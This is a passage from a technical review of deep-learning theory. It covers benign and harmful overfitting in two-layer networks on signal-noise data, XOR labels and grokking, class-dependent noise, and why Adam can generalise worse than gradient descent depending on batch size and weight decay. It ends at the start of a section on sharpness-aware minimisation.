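Let n = 100, d = 10,000 and σ_p = 1, so the noise vectors have length 100. The two responses are equal when ‖μ‖⁴ = d/n = 100, or ‖μ‖ ≈ 3.2, which is about 3% of the length of the noise. The table treats the network as a single linear filter, omits constants and gives responses in units of ρ. The last row assumes p = 0.1.

| | ‖μ‖ = 1 | ‖μ‖ = 3.2 | ‖μ‖ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
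| Response to the signal | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Typical response to fresh noise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Response to a flipped training example, towards its wrong label | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Probability of missing the true label of a new input | 46% | 16% | 0.02% |
| Test error | 47% | 23% | 10% |

With ‖μ‖ = 6, the network has memorised every training example, and the memorised noise contributes more to its output on those examples than the signal does. On a training example with a flipped label, the noise response of 1 outweighs the signal response of 0.36, so the network gives the wrong label it was trained on. On a new input, the memorised noise has almost no effect and the signal determines the output, so the overfitting is benign.

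The same arithmetic explains why the theorem requires d to be well above n‖μ‖²/σ_p². If ‖μ‖ were above 10 in this example, the signal response would exceed 1, and memorising all examples equally would no longer fit the flipped ones. The network would have to memorise the flipped examples more strongly than the rest, so the g_i would no longer be balanced. The simple argument therefore works when ‖μ‖ is between (d/n)^(1/4)σ_p and (d/n)^(1/2)σ_p, or between 3.2 and 10 here. The example only illustrates the scaling, because d equals n² and the proof requires a larger dimension.

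Kou and colleagues describe the change from benign to harmful overfitting as a sharp transition, in the sense that the two conditions differ only by a constant factor. In the table, the error changes gradually, falling from 47% to 10% as the signal becomes six times as long. If n, d and ‖μ‖ grew together so that n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) stayed near 1, this calculation would give an error that stays at an intermediate level, much like the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues observed.

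### Why the activation function matters so much

Both thresholds can use the same quantities. Since ‖μ‖ = SNR·σ_p√d, the ReLU condition n‖μ‖⁴ > σ_p⁴d is the same as n·d·SNR⁴ > 1, whereas for q = 3 the condition is n·SNR³ > 1. The extra factor of d makes a large difference:

| Signal length at the crossing (n = 100, σ_p = 1, constants omitted) | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU: (d/n)^(1/4) | 3.2 | 10 |
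| q = 3: √d/n^(1/3) | 22 | 215 |

With q > 2, whichever component of the filters grows more slowly, signal or noise, stays near its starting value. If the noise grows faster, the filters contain almost no signal, so the network can't identify the labels of new inputs, even though the memorised noise has little effect on them.

With ReLU, γ keeps growing in proportion to the noise coefficients, even when they are far larger than γ. To classify a new input correctly, the network only needs enough signal to outweigh the memorised noise's effect on that input, which is very small in high dimension. For ‖μ‖ = 6 and d = 10,000, n·SNR³ is about 0.02, so by these scalings a network with cubed activations memorises the noise and fails to generalise on data that a ReLU network handles well.

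A claim that a network "learns noise instead of signal" may therefore depend on q > 2. This matters for the results on optimisers and data augmentation that use such powers, because their networks can lose a signal that a ReLU network would have kept.

### What the simulations show

Kou and colleagues tested their result on data generated from the model, with 20 training examples, 10 filters of each sign, σ_p = 1 and 10% of labels flipped. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11, trained each network for 100 steps and measured its error on 1,000 new inputs. Training loss was below 0.01 in all settings. As the theorem predicts, test error was low when the signal was strong and the dimension low, and high when the signal was weak and the dimension high. With ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, test error reached the optimum of 0.1 while the training loss approached zero.

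That last setting lies outside the theorem's conditions, since n² = 400 and n‖μ‖² = 500 both exceed d = 100. Benign overfitting therefore also occurs where the proof does not apply. The setting also indicates how loose the proof's constants can be. Kou and colleagues found that the gap between the network's outputs on its best-fitted and worst-fitted training examples stayed below 6. A gap of 6 would still allow the loss derivatives to differ by a factor of about e⁶, or 400, whereas the informal calculation treats them as equal.

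Each run has only 20 examples, about two of them mislabelled, and the predicted crossing moves only from about 1.5 to 2.7 over the whole range of dimensions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two regimes exist than that the power in the threshold is exactly four.

### Signal and noise in the same vector

Frei and colleagues proved a similar bound at about the same time as Cao and colleagues, but without patches. Their input is a single vector, yμ plus noise, where y is the true label, and their network is fully connected, so each neuron receives the sum of signal and noise. The activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. An adversary may choose which labels to flip depending on the input, as long as the overall flip rate p stays below a small constant. For noise of unit variance, they prove that the network fits all the training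 labels and has a test error of at most p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)), where C is a constant. The result holds for any number of neurons.

Like the bound for convolutional networks, this one contains n‖μ‖⁴/d. Frei and colleagues do not prove a matching theorem for harmful overfitting, but they cite a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen that applies to all learning methods on Gaussian data of this kind. It implies that when n‖μ‖⁴ is far below d, no method can guarantee an error close to the optimum. The difficulty then lies in the data, and a method that avoided overfitting would do no better.

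In the two-patch model, by contrast, the signal patch is exactly μ or −μ in every example, so a program that looked for a patch that recurs, up to its sign, would find the signal after a few examples. With more examples, it could work out which sign goes with which label, even though some labels are flipped. The data contain enough information far below the threshold, so the harmful regime in this model is a failure of gradient descent on this particular network.

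Linear models have the same threshold. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, note that earlier bounds for linear logistic regression imply the same conditions for small and large test error. So when the best classifier for the data is linear, these theorems imply that a neural network needs as strong a signal as a linear model does.

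### Labels that no linear model can learn

Meng and colleagues therefore change the rule for the labels. For two perpendicular vectors a and b, the signal patch is ±(a + b) when the label is +1 and ±(a − b) when it is −1. This is an XOR rule, because the label depends on whether a and b appear with the same sign. Negating an input leaves its label unchanged but flips the sign of the output of any linear classifier without an offset, so every such classifier is wrong half the time. As before, each input also has a noise patch, and some labels are flipped.

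A two-layer ReLU network can still learn this rule, and the threshold for n‖μ‖⁴ is again a constant times σ_p⁴d. By chance, some positive filters start out pointing slightly towards a + b and others towards −(a + b). Each keeps growing in its own direction, so together they detect both versions of the positive signal. The negative filters do the same for a − b. Here the non-linear network learns a rule that a linear model cannot, without needing a higher order of signal strength.

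This result requires the cosine between the two signal directions, a + b and a − b, to be below 1/2. If the cosine is high, examples of one class also push filters along the other class's signal. Meng and colleagues can show only that the loss derivatives of any two examples differ by at most a factor of about 2, so they can rule out this wrong push winning only when twice the cosine is below 1. Their second theorem covers more similar directions, but it requires a higher dimension and a particular starting scale, and it leaves a gap between the conditions for benign and harmful overfitting. The gap widens as the number of filters grows and as the two directions get closer.

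Their simulations use a cosine of 0.8, in the harder range, with 40 filters of each sign and 10% flipped labels. In one set, d was 200 and n ranged from 4 to 598. In the other, n was 80 and d ranged from 10 to 406. They plotted test accuracy with n on one axis and σ_p⁴d/‖μ‖⁴ on the other, and the lines of equal accuracy were straight, as the simple threshold predicts. This suggests that the restriction to cosines below 1/2 comes from the proof. The plot also tests the fourth power more directly than Kou and colleagues did, because a different power would have bent the lines.

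With XOR labels, generalisation can also depend on when training stops. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study fully connected ReLU networks on four clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂. The first two clusters have label +1 and the others −1, with a small fraction of labels flipped. They prove that after one step of gradient descent the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but has a test error close to 50%. Some steps later, it still fits all the flipped labels, but its test error on correctly labelled data is close to zero. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

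After the first step, the network behaves like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. It fits any labels in high dimension, like the memorising filter in the first section, but it cannot represent the XOR rule. In later steps, the positive neurons turn towards μ₁ or −μ₁ and lose alignment with μ₂, while the negative neurons turn towards μ₂ or −μ₂ and lose alignment with μ₁. Xu and colleagues confirmed this sequence in 100 runs with 40,000 dimensions, 200 examples, 1,000 neurons and 5% flipped labels. A smaller step size delayed both fitting and generalisation.

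Their proof covers only the first √n steps, because they cannot show that the loss derivatives stay nearly equal after that. It also requires a stronger signal, with ‖μ‖⁴ above roughly n·d, whereas the threshold of Meng and colleagues is d/n. But it shows that random test predictions after a perfect fit may be temporary. Kou and colleagues' analysis has no such delay, because signal and noise keep the same proportion throughout.

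### When the noise depends on the class

All the results so far treat memorised noise as useless at best. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* argues that this does not match practice. Large networks rarely show the harmful overfitting that the theory predicts for noisy data, and Feldman and Zhang found in 2020 that networks need to memorise atypical training examples to reach near-optimal accuracy. The paper traces the mismatch to the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class. In photographs, the variation left after removing a class's common feature differs between classes. Similarly, handwritten 1s vary in different ways from handwritten 8s.

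The revised model has K classes. An input from class k contains a feature vector u_k in one patch and noise A_kζ in the other. The entries of ζ are independent and symmetric around zero, and the class-specific matrix A_k determines how much the noise varies in each direction. The noise is orthogonal to every feature vector.

Let s_kj be the typical size of the inner product between a noise vector from class k and an independent one from class j, and let n_k be the number of training examples in class k. For a ReLU network that has reached a low training loss, the main theorem has three parts, again up to constants:

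1. If n_k²‖u_k‖⁴ is larger than n_j·s_kj² for every other class j, the test error on class k is exponentially small in the ratio of the two.
2. If n_k·s_kk² is larger than n_j·s_kj² for every other class j, the test error is small on "long-tailed" inputs from class k.
3. If both conditions fail clearly, the test error on class k is at least a constant.

The first part generalises the threshold of Kou and colleagues. When the two classes are equally large and have the same Gaussian noise, s_kj is about σ_p²√d, and the condition reduces to their threshold, n‖u‖⁴ > σ_p⁴d.

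The second part is new, and it works because ReLU discards negative responses. Filters for class k have memorised noise vectors from class k, so their inner products with new noise from that class are larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative, than with noise from another class. Only the positive ones add to the total, so the filters for the correct class tend to give the largest total. Suppose the noise in each of two classes varies equally in 200 directions, 100 of which they share. Then s_kk² is twice s_kj², and with equal class sizes the ratio in the second condition is 2. If the noise had the same distribution in both classes, the ratio would be 1 and memorisation would give no advantage.

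The earlier theorems still hold, because the paper changes the data so that the noise carries information about the label. By memorising the noise, the network learns roughly how each class varies, so part of what counts as noise in the original model is now a second, weaker signal.

The guarantee in the second part is also limited to long-tailed inputs, which the theorem defines using the trained network. An input is long-tailed if its noise produces a response from the correct class's filters at least L times the typical size. This definition selects inputs on which the memorised noise already helps, and the theorem does not bound their share of the test data. When only the second condition holds, the theorem gives no bound on the error over all inputs.

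The paper's simulations go further than its theorem. They used five classes, 1,000 dimensions, 100 neurons and 100 training examples per class, and varied the feature strength and the ratio in the second condition, from 1 to 1,400. At high ratios, test accuracy was nearly optimal over the whole test set even when the features had almost no strength. With negligible features, adding examples to all classes equally did not change accuracy. This fits the theorem, because n_k and n_j then cancel. Adding examples improved accuracy when the features were strong and the ratio was 1.2.

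The ratio also depends on the balance between classes. In the example with 200 directions, giving the other class four times as many examples lowers the ratio from 2 to 0.5. The paper offers this as an explanation for the finding that adding data from a majority group can reduce accuracy on a minority. The theorem supports this explanation only indirectly, because the upper bound on the error rises but the error itself may not.

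For real images, the paper scores each training example by how much its removal reduces the overall size of its class's estimated covariance matrix, which describes how the class varies. The high-scoring images were scrawled digits in MNIST and hard-to-classify objects in CIFAR-10. Removing them before training lowered test accuracy considerably more than removing the same share of low-scoring images. This agrees with the theory, but low-scoring images are typical of their class and probably close to redundant, so the result would also fit many other explanations. An atypical image may also contain a rare feature that a network can learn in the ordinary way. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change how the noise varies within a class while keeping the recognisable features the same, as the simulations did.

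## Why can Adam generalise worse than gradient descent, and when does it not?

Adam changes every weight by roughly the same amount in each step, regardless of the size of its gradient. In the signal-noise model, this can change what the network learns. Zou and colleagues proved that when the signal occupies one coordinate and the noise occupies many, gradient descent learns the signal while Adam memorises the noise, although both fit every training example. Their proof covers Adam only when each step uses the whole training set. Tang, Zhang and colleagues later proved in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) that Adam with small batches learns the signal in the same model.

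The question came from practice. Until about 2018, practitioners used Adam mainly for quick comparisons and relied on stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for the best accuracy on unseen data (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025, *Is your batch size the problem?*). SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Practitioners usually combined it with momentum, a running average of recent gradients.

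### Why Adam resembles sign gradient descent

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w. If g is the current gradient of the loss for that weight, one step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/√v

Here m averages the recent gradients and v averages their squares. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 or 0.999, so m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 100 or 1,000. Software also adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

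Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.001 for a long time. Then m and √v are both about 0.001, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by η. A weight whose gradient has been 10 also moves by η. As long as gradients change slowly, only their signs matter, and Adam behaves like sign gradient descent:

w ← w − η·sign(g)

With β₁ = β₂ = 0, Adam is identical to sign gradient descent. Zou and colleagues prove that in full-batch training with a small step size and β₂ ≥ β₁², the two also stay close, up to constant factors, except for weights whose gradient is close to zero. Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square give exponentially less weight to older gradients, so only recent steps matter, and the gradient hardly changes over those steps when the step size is small.

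### One signal coordinate against many noise coordinates

In the sparse data model of Zou and colleagues, the signal is μ = (1, 0, …, 0). The noise patch has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_p on s randomly chosen coordinates out of the other d − 1. It also contains the feature noise −αyμ, which is nonzero only in the first coordinate.

The proof sets s to about √d/n², which is small enough compared with d that, with high probability, no two training examples share a noise coordinate. The gradient on each noise coordinate then comes from only one example. The proof also sets σ_p slightly below 1/√s, which makes each noise vector slightly shorter than the signal.

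In a step of sign descent, a filter's first weight moves by η, so its inner product with the signal rises by η. To memorise the noise of example i, the filter moves each of the s weights on that example's noise coordinates by η in the direction of the noise value's sign, so its inner product with ξ_i rises by η times the sum of the absolute noise values. This gain is about 0.8·η·s·σ_p, because the average absolute value of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_p is about 0.8σ_p.

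| s = 100, σ_p = 0.1 | Signal | Noise of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero coordinates | 1 | 100 |
| Squared length | 1 | about 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | about 8 |
| Gain per step of sign descent | η | about 8η |

Under gradient descent, the growth rates derived earlier favour the signal. With 200 training examples, about 100 positive ones push a positive filter towards the signal, while only one pushes it towards the noise vector ξ_i. The signal and ξ_i have equal squared lengths, so if the filter starts equally aligned with both, its alignment with the signal grows about 100 times as fast.

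Sign descent loses this advantage. In the same example, the gradient on the signal coordinate is about 1,250 times as large as on a typical noise coordinate, because it sums 100 contributions of size 1 instead of one contribution of size 0.08. Sign descent still moves both weights by η. More training data would help gradient descent further, because its condition for learning the signal contains n. It would not help full-batch sign descent until the examples' noise coordinates began to overlap.

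### How the learned signal reverses

Memorising the noise faster does not by itself ruin predictions. Without feature noise, the signal's inner product in this example would be about 1/8 when the noise inner products reach 1, and it would have the correct sign. In the setting of the proof, a new input's noise hardly ever falls on a memorised coordinate, so even this weak signal could decide the label. Predictions go wrong because the feature noise reverses the sign of the signal's inner product.

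For a positive filter w, the first weight moves in the direction of the sign of

Σ_i g_i·[σ′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩) − α·σ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩)] − nλw₁

where g_i is the loss derivative from the earlier sections, λ is the strength of weight decay and w₁ is the first weight. The first term in the brackets comes from the signal patch and pushes w₁ up. The second comes from the feature noise and pushes it down. At the start the first term is larger, because α is small and the two inner products are similar. But the slope σ′ increases with its argument, so the second term catches up as the filter memorises the noise.

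With q = 3, the slope is three times the square of the inner product. If x is the filter's inner product with the signal and z its inner product with the noise of a typical positive example, the direction reverses when α·z² exceeds x². For α = 0.2, that happens once z is more than 2.24 times x. Let both start at 0.01, and let η = 0.00005:

- For about 40 steps, both rise. At the end of this phase x is about 0.012 and z about 0.027.
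- The signal term is now the smaller one, so x falls by η per step while z keeps rising by 8η.
- After about 2,500 steps z reaches 1, and x is about −0.11.

The positive filters now respond to −μ, and the negative filters to μ. This does little harm on the training data, because the network can classify those examples correctly from the noise it has memorised. On a new positive input, the signal patch activates the negative filters.

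### Why weight decay cannot undo it

The weight decay penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights, has almost no effect while the network is learning its training examples, because λ is small and the loss gradients are much larger than the penalty's gradients. Once the network fits the examples, the loss gradients shrink and the penalty starts to matter.

By then the filters have memorised noise, and the penalty pulls weights towards zero without favouring the signal. If it shrinks the memorised noise, the loss on those examples rises, and the gradient is largest along the noise directions, where the filter's slope is already steep. That gradient restores the noise and, through the feature noise, keeps pushing the first weight the wrong way. Zou and colleagues prove that the noise inner products stay at order one for the rest of training, up to logarithmic factors, while the signal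 inner product stays negative or no larger than one step. Gradient descent keeps its early pattern in the same way.

The early difference between Adam and gradient descent lasts only because the objective is non-convex. A convex objective with weight decay has a single minimum, so both optimisers reach the same solution.

### The theorem and its synthetic test

In the theorem for the two-layer network, Adam and gradient descent start from the same random weights and use the same form of weight decay. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, both reach zero training error. Gradient descent's test error tends to zero as the problem grows, while full-batch Adam's is at least 1/2 minus a vanishing term. The guarantees on the remaining gradient are stronger for Adam, which fits its reputation for fast training.

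Zou and colleagues tested this on data with d = 1,000, n = 200, s = 100, σ_p = 0.1 and α = 0.2, using cubed activations and 10,000 training steps. Both methods reached zero training error, but on 10,000 new inputs gradient descent had a test error of 0 and Adam had a test error of 0.884. In the Adam run, the signal's inner product rose briefly and then reversed, while the noise inner products rose steadily before levelling off.

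An error of 0.884 is far worse than guessing. Inverting every prediction would give 88.4% accuracy, so the network has learned a useful rule with the wrong sign. This agrees with the reversal mechanism and would be hard to explain if Adam had learned nothing about the signal.

The test also falls far outside the proof's conditions. For n = 200 and s = 100, setting s = √d/n² would require about 16 trillion dimensions. The test uses d = 1,000, so each noise coordinate is non-zero in about 20 of the 200 examples. Different examples therefore often push the same weight in opposite directions, and the noise gains less than 8η per step. The reversal still happens, which suggests that the proof's requirement of non-overlapping noise is stricter than necessary.

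For real images, the paper offers only a picture of the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which Zou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with both optimisers. Adam's filters look noisier, but that could have other causes, and the picture does not measure how much of any training image the filters have memorised.

### Small batches favour the signal

Practitioners almost never run Adam on a whole dataset at once. For SGD, using small batches matters little for the theory, because the average of many small-batch steps follows the full gradient. Adam normalises each step by the size of recent gradients, so small-batch Adam can behave differently from full-batch Adam no matter how small the step size is.

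Tang and colleagues keep the same data and network but divide the n examples into batches of size B. One pass through the data, called an epoch, then takes n/B steps. The signal is in every example, so it gains η in each of those steps. The noise of example i is in only one batch per epoch, so sign descent adds to it only once. With n = 200 and the noise from the table above, the gains per epoch are:

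| Batch size | Steps per epoch | Signal | Noise of one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (full batch) | 1 | η | 8η |
| 100 | 2 | 2η | 8η |
| 25 | 8 | 8η | 8η |
| 2 | 100 | 100η | 8η |

Small batches restore the advantage that a pattern shared by many examples loses under sign descent, because the pattern now receives many separate steps. In this example, the two gains are equal at a batch size of about 25.

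Adam with the usual weight decay has a second protection. It adds the penalty's gradient, λw, to the loss gradient before normalising. Between two appearances of example i, the weights on its noise coordinates have no loss gradient, only the tiny λw, which Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients. Once example i's gradient has faded from Adam's running averages, this ratio is close to 1 again, and each weight moves almost a full step towards zero. This erases what the network has memorised before the example returns. Tang and colleagues prove that the noise inner products never exceed roughly what a single step adds.

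AdamW, a common variant, separates the two parts. It normalises only the loss gradient and shrinks the weights directly:

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·m/√v

AdamW shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. This shrinkage is too weak to erase the noise learned from a training example before that example appears again, so noise builds up from epoch to epoch. The theorem for AdamW therefore requires smaller batches, so that the signal is learned faster than the noise accumulates.

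### The conditions on batch size and weight decay

| | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Test error at least about 1/2 | n/B stays constant as n grows | n/B stays constant, or is well below s·σ_p |
| Test error near zero | n/B at least of order log(1/ε) | n/B also well above both s·σ_p and √n |
| Weight decay λ in these theorems | well below σ_0^(q−2)·σ_p/n | between min(B²/n, 1) and 1, up to logarithms |

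All of these theorems also give zero training error. The term log(1/ε) reflects how long Adam's averages take to forget an example. It is about 18 for ε = 10⁻⁸, but the theorem hides a constant that depends on β₁ and β₂. AdamW's √n condition concerns new inputs, whose fresh noise can overlap with what the network has memorised. The bound on the network's response to this overlap is about B/√n, so B must be well below √n to keep the bound small.

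The ranges of λ differ because Adam normalises the penalty along with the loss. At the start of training, a filter's inner product with the signal is about σ_0, so the loss gradient on the signal coordinate is about σ_0^(q−1), while the penalty's is about λσ_0. If λ is well above σ_0^(q−2), the penalty determines the sign of nearly every update, and Adam moves the weights towards zero in full-sized steps, so the network learns nothing. In AdamW, a large λ cannot change the sign of the normalised loss gradient, so the network can still start learning.

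Tang and colleagues repeated the synthetic test of Zou and colleagues with batches. Every run in this table fitted all the training examples:

| Test error | Batch size 100 | Batch size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, λ = 0.00001 | 0.9545 | 0 |
| AdamW, λ = 0.01 | 0.5485 | 0 |

With σ_0 = 0.01 and q = 3, the upper limit σ_0^(q−2) on Adam's weight decay λ is 0.01. Adam failed to train at λ = 0.05, which is above this limit, whereas AdamW gave similar results at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.5.

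The revision weakens the original explanation for why Adam generalises worse than gradient descent on images. Practitioners saw that gap when training with batches, often of about a hundred images out of tens of thousands, but in the model, Adam with such batches should do about as well as gradient descent. The theory now accounts for poor generalisation at very large batch sizes, and explaining the older observation requires another cause or a less idealised version of the model.

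### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Tang and colleagues trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs without data augmentation. They used seven batch sizes from 16 to 8,192 and reported the best test error over three learning rates. For both Adam and AdamW, test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold. The pattern held across five random seeds and nine settings of β₁ and β₂.

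They then fixed the batch size at 16 and varied the weight decay λ. Adam's test error jumped when λ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW still performed well at 0.5. This agrees with the theory's ranking, though the two values of λ are not directly comparable, because Adam normalises the decay term along with the gradient, while AdamW uses λ to shrink the weights directly.

A larger test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with only 100 training images per class. Training ran for 90 epochs at batch sizes from 64 to 32,768. Top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses) again rose with batch size for both optimisers, and Adam was again more sensitive to weight decay.

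The weight-decay results are more convincing than the batch-size results, because all runs at a fixed batch size take the same number of steps. The batch-size results have a serious confounder, which is that the number of epochs is fixed, so a larger batch means fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, the number of steps falls from about 312,000 with batches of 16 to only about 600 or 700 with batches of 8,192. On the ImageNet subset, it falls from about 140,000 to about 300. The learning rate there was 0.0001 for every batch size, so with the largest batches each weight could move by only about 0.03 during the whole run. Such a network may generalise badly because it has barely trained.

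The theorem predicts a network that fits its training data but fails on new data. A test of this prediction would compare runs with different batch sizes after they had reached the same training error, and would include SGD at each batch size to see whether the effect is specific to Adam. It should also rule out explanations that do not involve noise patches. For example, *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) connects batch size and the choice of β₁ and β₂ to how flat the loss is around the solution, and many researchers associate flatness with better generalisation.

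### Is sign descent a fair stand-in for Adam?

With small batches, whether Adam generalises worse than gradient descent depends on how quickly its running averages discount past gradients. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies this for linear classifiers, where many weight vectors fit the training data and the optimiser determines which one training approaches. Gradient descent approaches the one with the largest margin relative to its Euclidean length. Full-batch Adam, like sign descent, approaches the one with the largest margin relative to its largest absolute weight.

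Baek and colleagues constructed datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably approaches the same solution as gradient descent. Sign descent with enough momentum, by contrast, keeps its own solution at every batch size. The reason for the difference is the denominator. Small-batch Adam averages the squares of individual examples' gradients, which is not the same as squaring the average gradient. When β₂ is close to 1, its progress over an epoch is approximately proportional to

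(average gradient) / √(sum of the squared gradients of the individual examples)

for each weight. On the signal coordinate, where all n examples have a similar gradient, this ratio is about 1/√n. On a noise coordinate, where only one example has a gradient, it is 1/n. The signal coordinate therefore moves about √n times as fast as a noise coordinate, whereas simple sign descent with one example per step would make it n times as fast.

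This affects the synthetic test above. If Tang and colleagues used the software default of β₂ = 0.999, v averages over about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs at a batch size of 2, so it still reflects an example's previous gradients when that example returns. For n = 200, √n is about 14, while the noise gains a factor of 8 from its many coordinates. By this rough calculation, small-batch Adam still favours the signal, but by much less than the 100 to 8 in the table of gains per epoch. This more faithful description of Adam would therefore probably change the exact batch-size threshold.

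### How much depends on the form of the data

Rotating the data changes the vectors' coordinates, which does not affect gradient descent but can reverse the result for sign descent. If the signal keeps its length of 1 but spreads evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, each has a value of about 0.03. The absolute values then sum to about 32, so a sign-descent step along the signal increases the weights' inner product with it by 32η instead of η. The signal would also determine the sign of most weight updates, because at each coordinate 100 examples contribute 0.03 in the same direction, while the noise contributes a few values of about 0.1 with random signs. Full-batch Adam would then learn the signal easily.

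Whether Adam has a disadvantage depends on whether useful patterns are concentrated in fewer coordinates than noise is. A concentrated signal is plausible if the inputs represent middle-layer activations, which are often sparse, but the noise in such a layer may be sparse too. Nobody can measure the relevant s from a photograph, and real networks' hidden layers keep changing during training.

Feature noise is just as important to the result, because without it Adam would learn the signal weakly but correctly. In the model, every example contains feature noise at the same strength and with the wrong sign. Zou and colleagues call this an extreme case and say that their analysis extends to several signals and to examples that contain only some of these components. Weak traces of the wrong class are common in photographs, but they probably differ from image to image, which would make their push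 against the signal less consistent.

The reversal also needs an activation whose slope increases with its input. The ordinary ReLU has slope 1 for every active patch, so the feature noise contributes at most α per example. With α = 0.2 and similar loss derivatives, it cannot outweigh the signal term. By this argument, a ReLU network trained with full-batch Adam would keep the correct sign.

### Large-batch vision models

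Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to what their theorems predict, and suggest that architecture and normalisation may be responsible. Part of the conflict may only be apparent, because the theory depends on the number of batches per epoch. On the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images, a batch size of 4,096 still gives about 300 batches per epoch, which is far from full-batch training. However, the small-batch theorem for AdamW requires at least √n batches per epoch, which is about 1,100 for this dataset.

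There is good evidence that architecture matters. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained a series of networks for one epoch on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, with a batch size of 1,024. They started from ResNet50 and added design choices from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. For each network, they tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers. The table gives the final training loss.

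| Network | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| with layer normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 |
| and GELU, a smooth activation | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| and depthwise convolutions | 6.071 | 6.791 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 |

On the same images, SGD is 13% better than Adam with the first network, but Adam is 15.5% better with the last. A theory that derives the difference between optimisers from the data alone cannot explain this reversal.

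However, these figures measure how quickly the optimisers reduce training loss. Zou and colleagues' theorem concerns two networks that both reach zero training error but perform differently on new inputs, so the experiment does not directly contradict it. The experiment does show that a practical comparison mixes how well an optimiser fits the data with how well the fitted network generalises, and that differences in fit can easily hide differences in generalisation.

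### Language data

Adam often does much better than SGD on text, a case that Zou and colleagues leave to future work. Srećković and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used batch sizes of 64, 256 and 1,024. Models trained with Adam predicted held-out text about equally well at all three sizes. SGD matched Adam at a batch size of 64 but fell further behind as batches grew. In longer runs with batches of 8 or 16 sequences, SGD beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

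Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also found that SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones in most of their tests on text, images, DNA and molecules. The switch happened at larger batch sizes for images than for the other data, which is consistent with SGD's long success on images.

The signal-noise theorems might suggest the opposite, since in them large batches hurt Adam. But the theorems describe a network that sees the same examples many times and can memorise them, whereas in the main language experiments of Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, the model sees each piece of text once. It therefore has little chance to benefit from memorising noise, and the optimiser that learns faster does better.

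When the same group trained a small language model for 80 epochs on a small set of stories, both optimisers brought the training loss close to zero, though SGD took longer. The theorems apply in this regime, but the experiment compared only training loss, so it doesn't show which model had memorised more.

The mechanism behind Adam's failure could be an advantage on text. According to Srećković and colleagues, Kunstner and colleagues (2024) found that SGD reduces the loss on rare words much more slowly than on common ones, while Adam makes steady progress on both. A word that appears in one example in a thousand contributes little to the average gradient, and Adam's normalisation compensates for that. This compensation is harmful in the two-patch model because a pattern found in only one example is always noise, but many rare patterns in language are real and will recur in new text.

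But rare words cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a model on human DNA using a vocabulary of five symbols, four of them about equally common, and SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's.

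## Do other changes to gradient descent favour signal over noise?

In the two-patch model, gradient descent can miss a signal that the data clearly contain, but a different training method may find it. Theorists have proved that sharpness-aware minimisation and deliberately added label noise can do this. The proofs for large learning rates and momentum use variants of the data with strong and weak signals. The theory for Muon, a newer optimiser, so far uses other feature models.

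### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights around which the loss stays low, not just weights at which it is low. Each step moves a fixed distance τ in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

ε = τ·∇L(W)/‖∇L(W)‖

W ← W − η·∇L(W + ε)

Each step therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one.

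The usual explanations of SAM rely on the curvature of the loss, which is poorly defined for ReLU networks because their loss has kinks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, look at individual filters instead. Like Kou and colleagues, they use a ReLU network and signal-noise data with flipped labels. They show that mini-batch SGD has the same threshold as full-batch gradient descent, n‖μ‖⁴ of order σ_p⁴d. A network trained first with SAM and then with SGD reaches a test error close to the flip rate p if ‖μ‖ exceeds σ_p by a logarithmic factor.

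For a fixed sample size, the signal length that SGD needs grows as d^(1/4), while the length SAM needs hardly changes with dimension. In the earlier example with 100 training examples and 10,000 dimensions, SGD needs only about 3.2σ_p, and the hidden constants and logarithms could cancel the difference between SGD and SAM. The theorem is therefore informative mainly when the dimension is far larger than the sample size.

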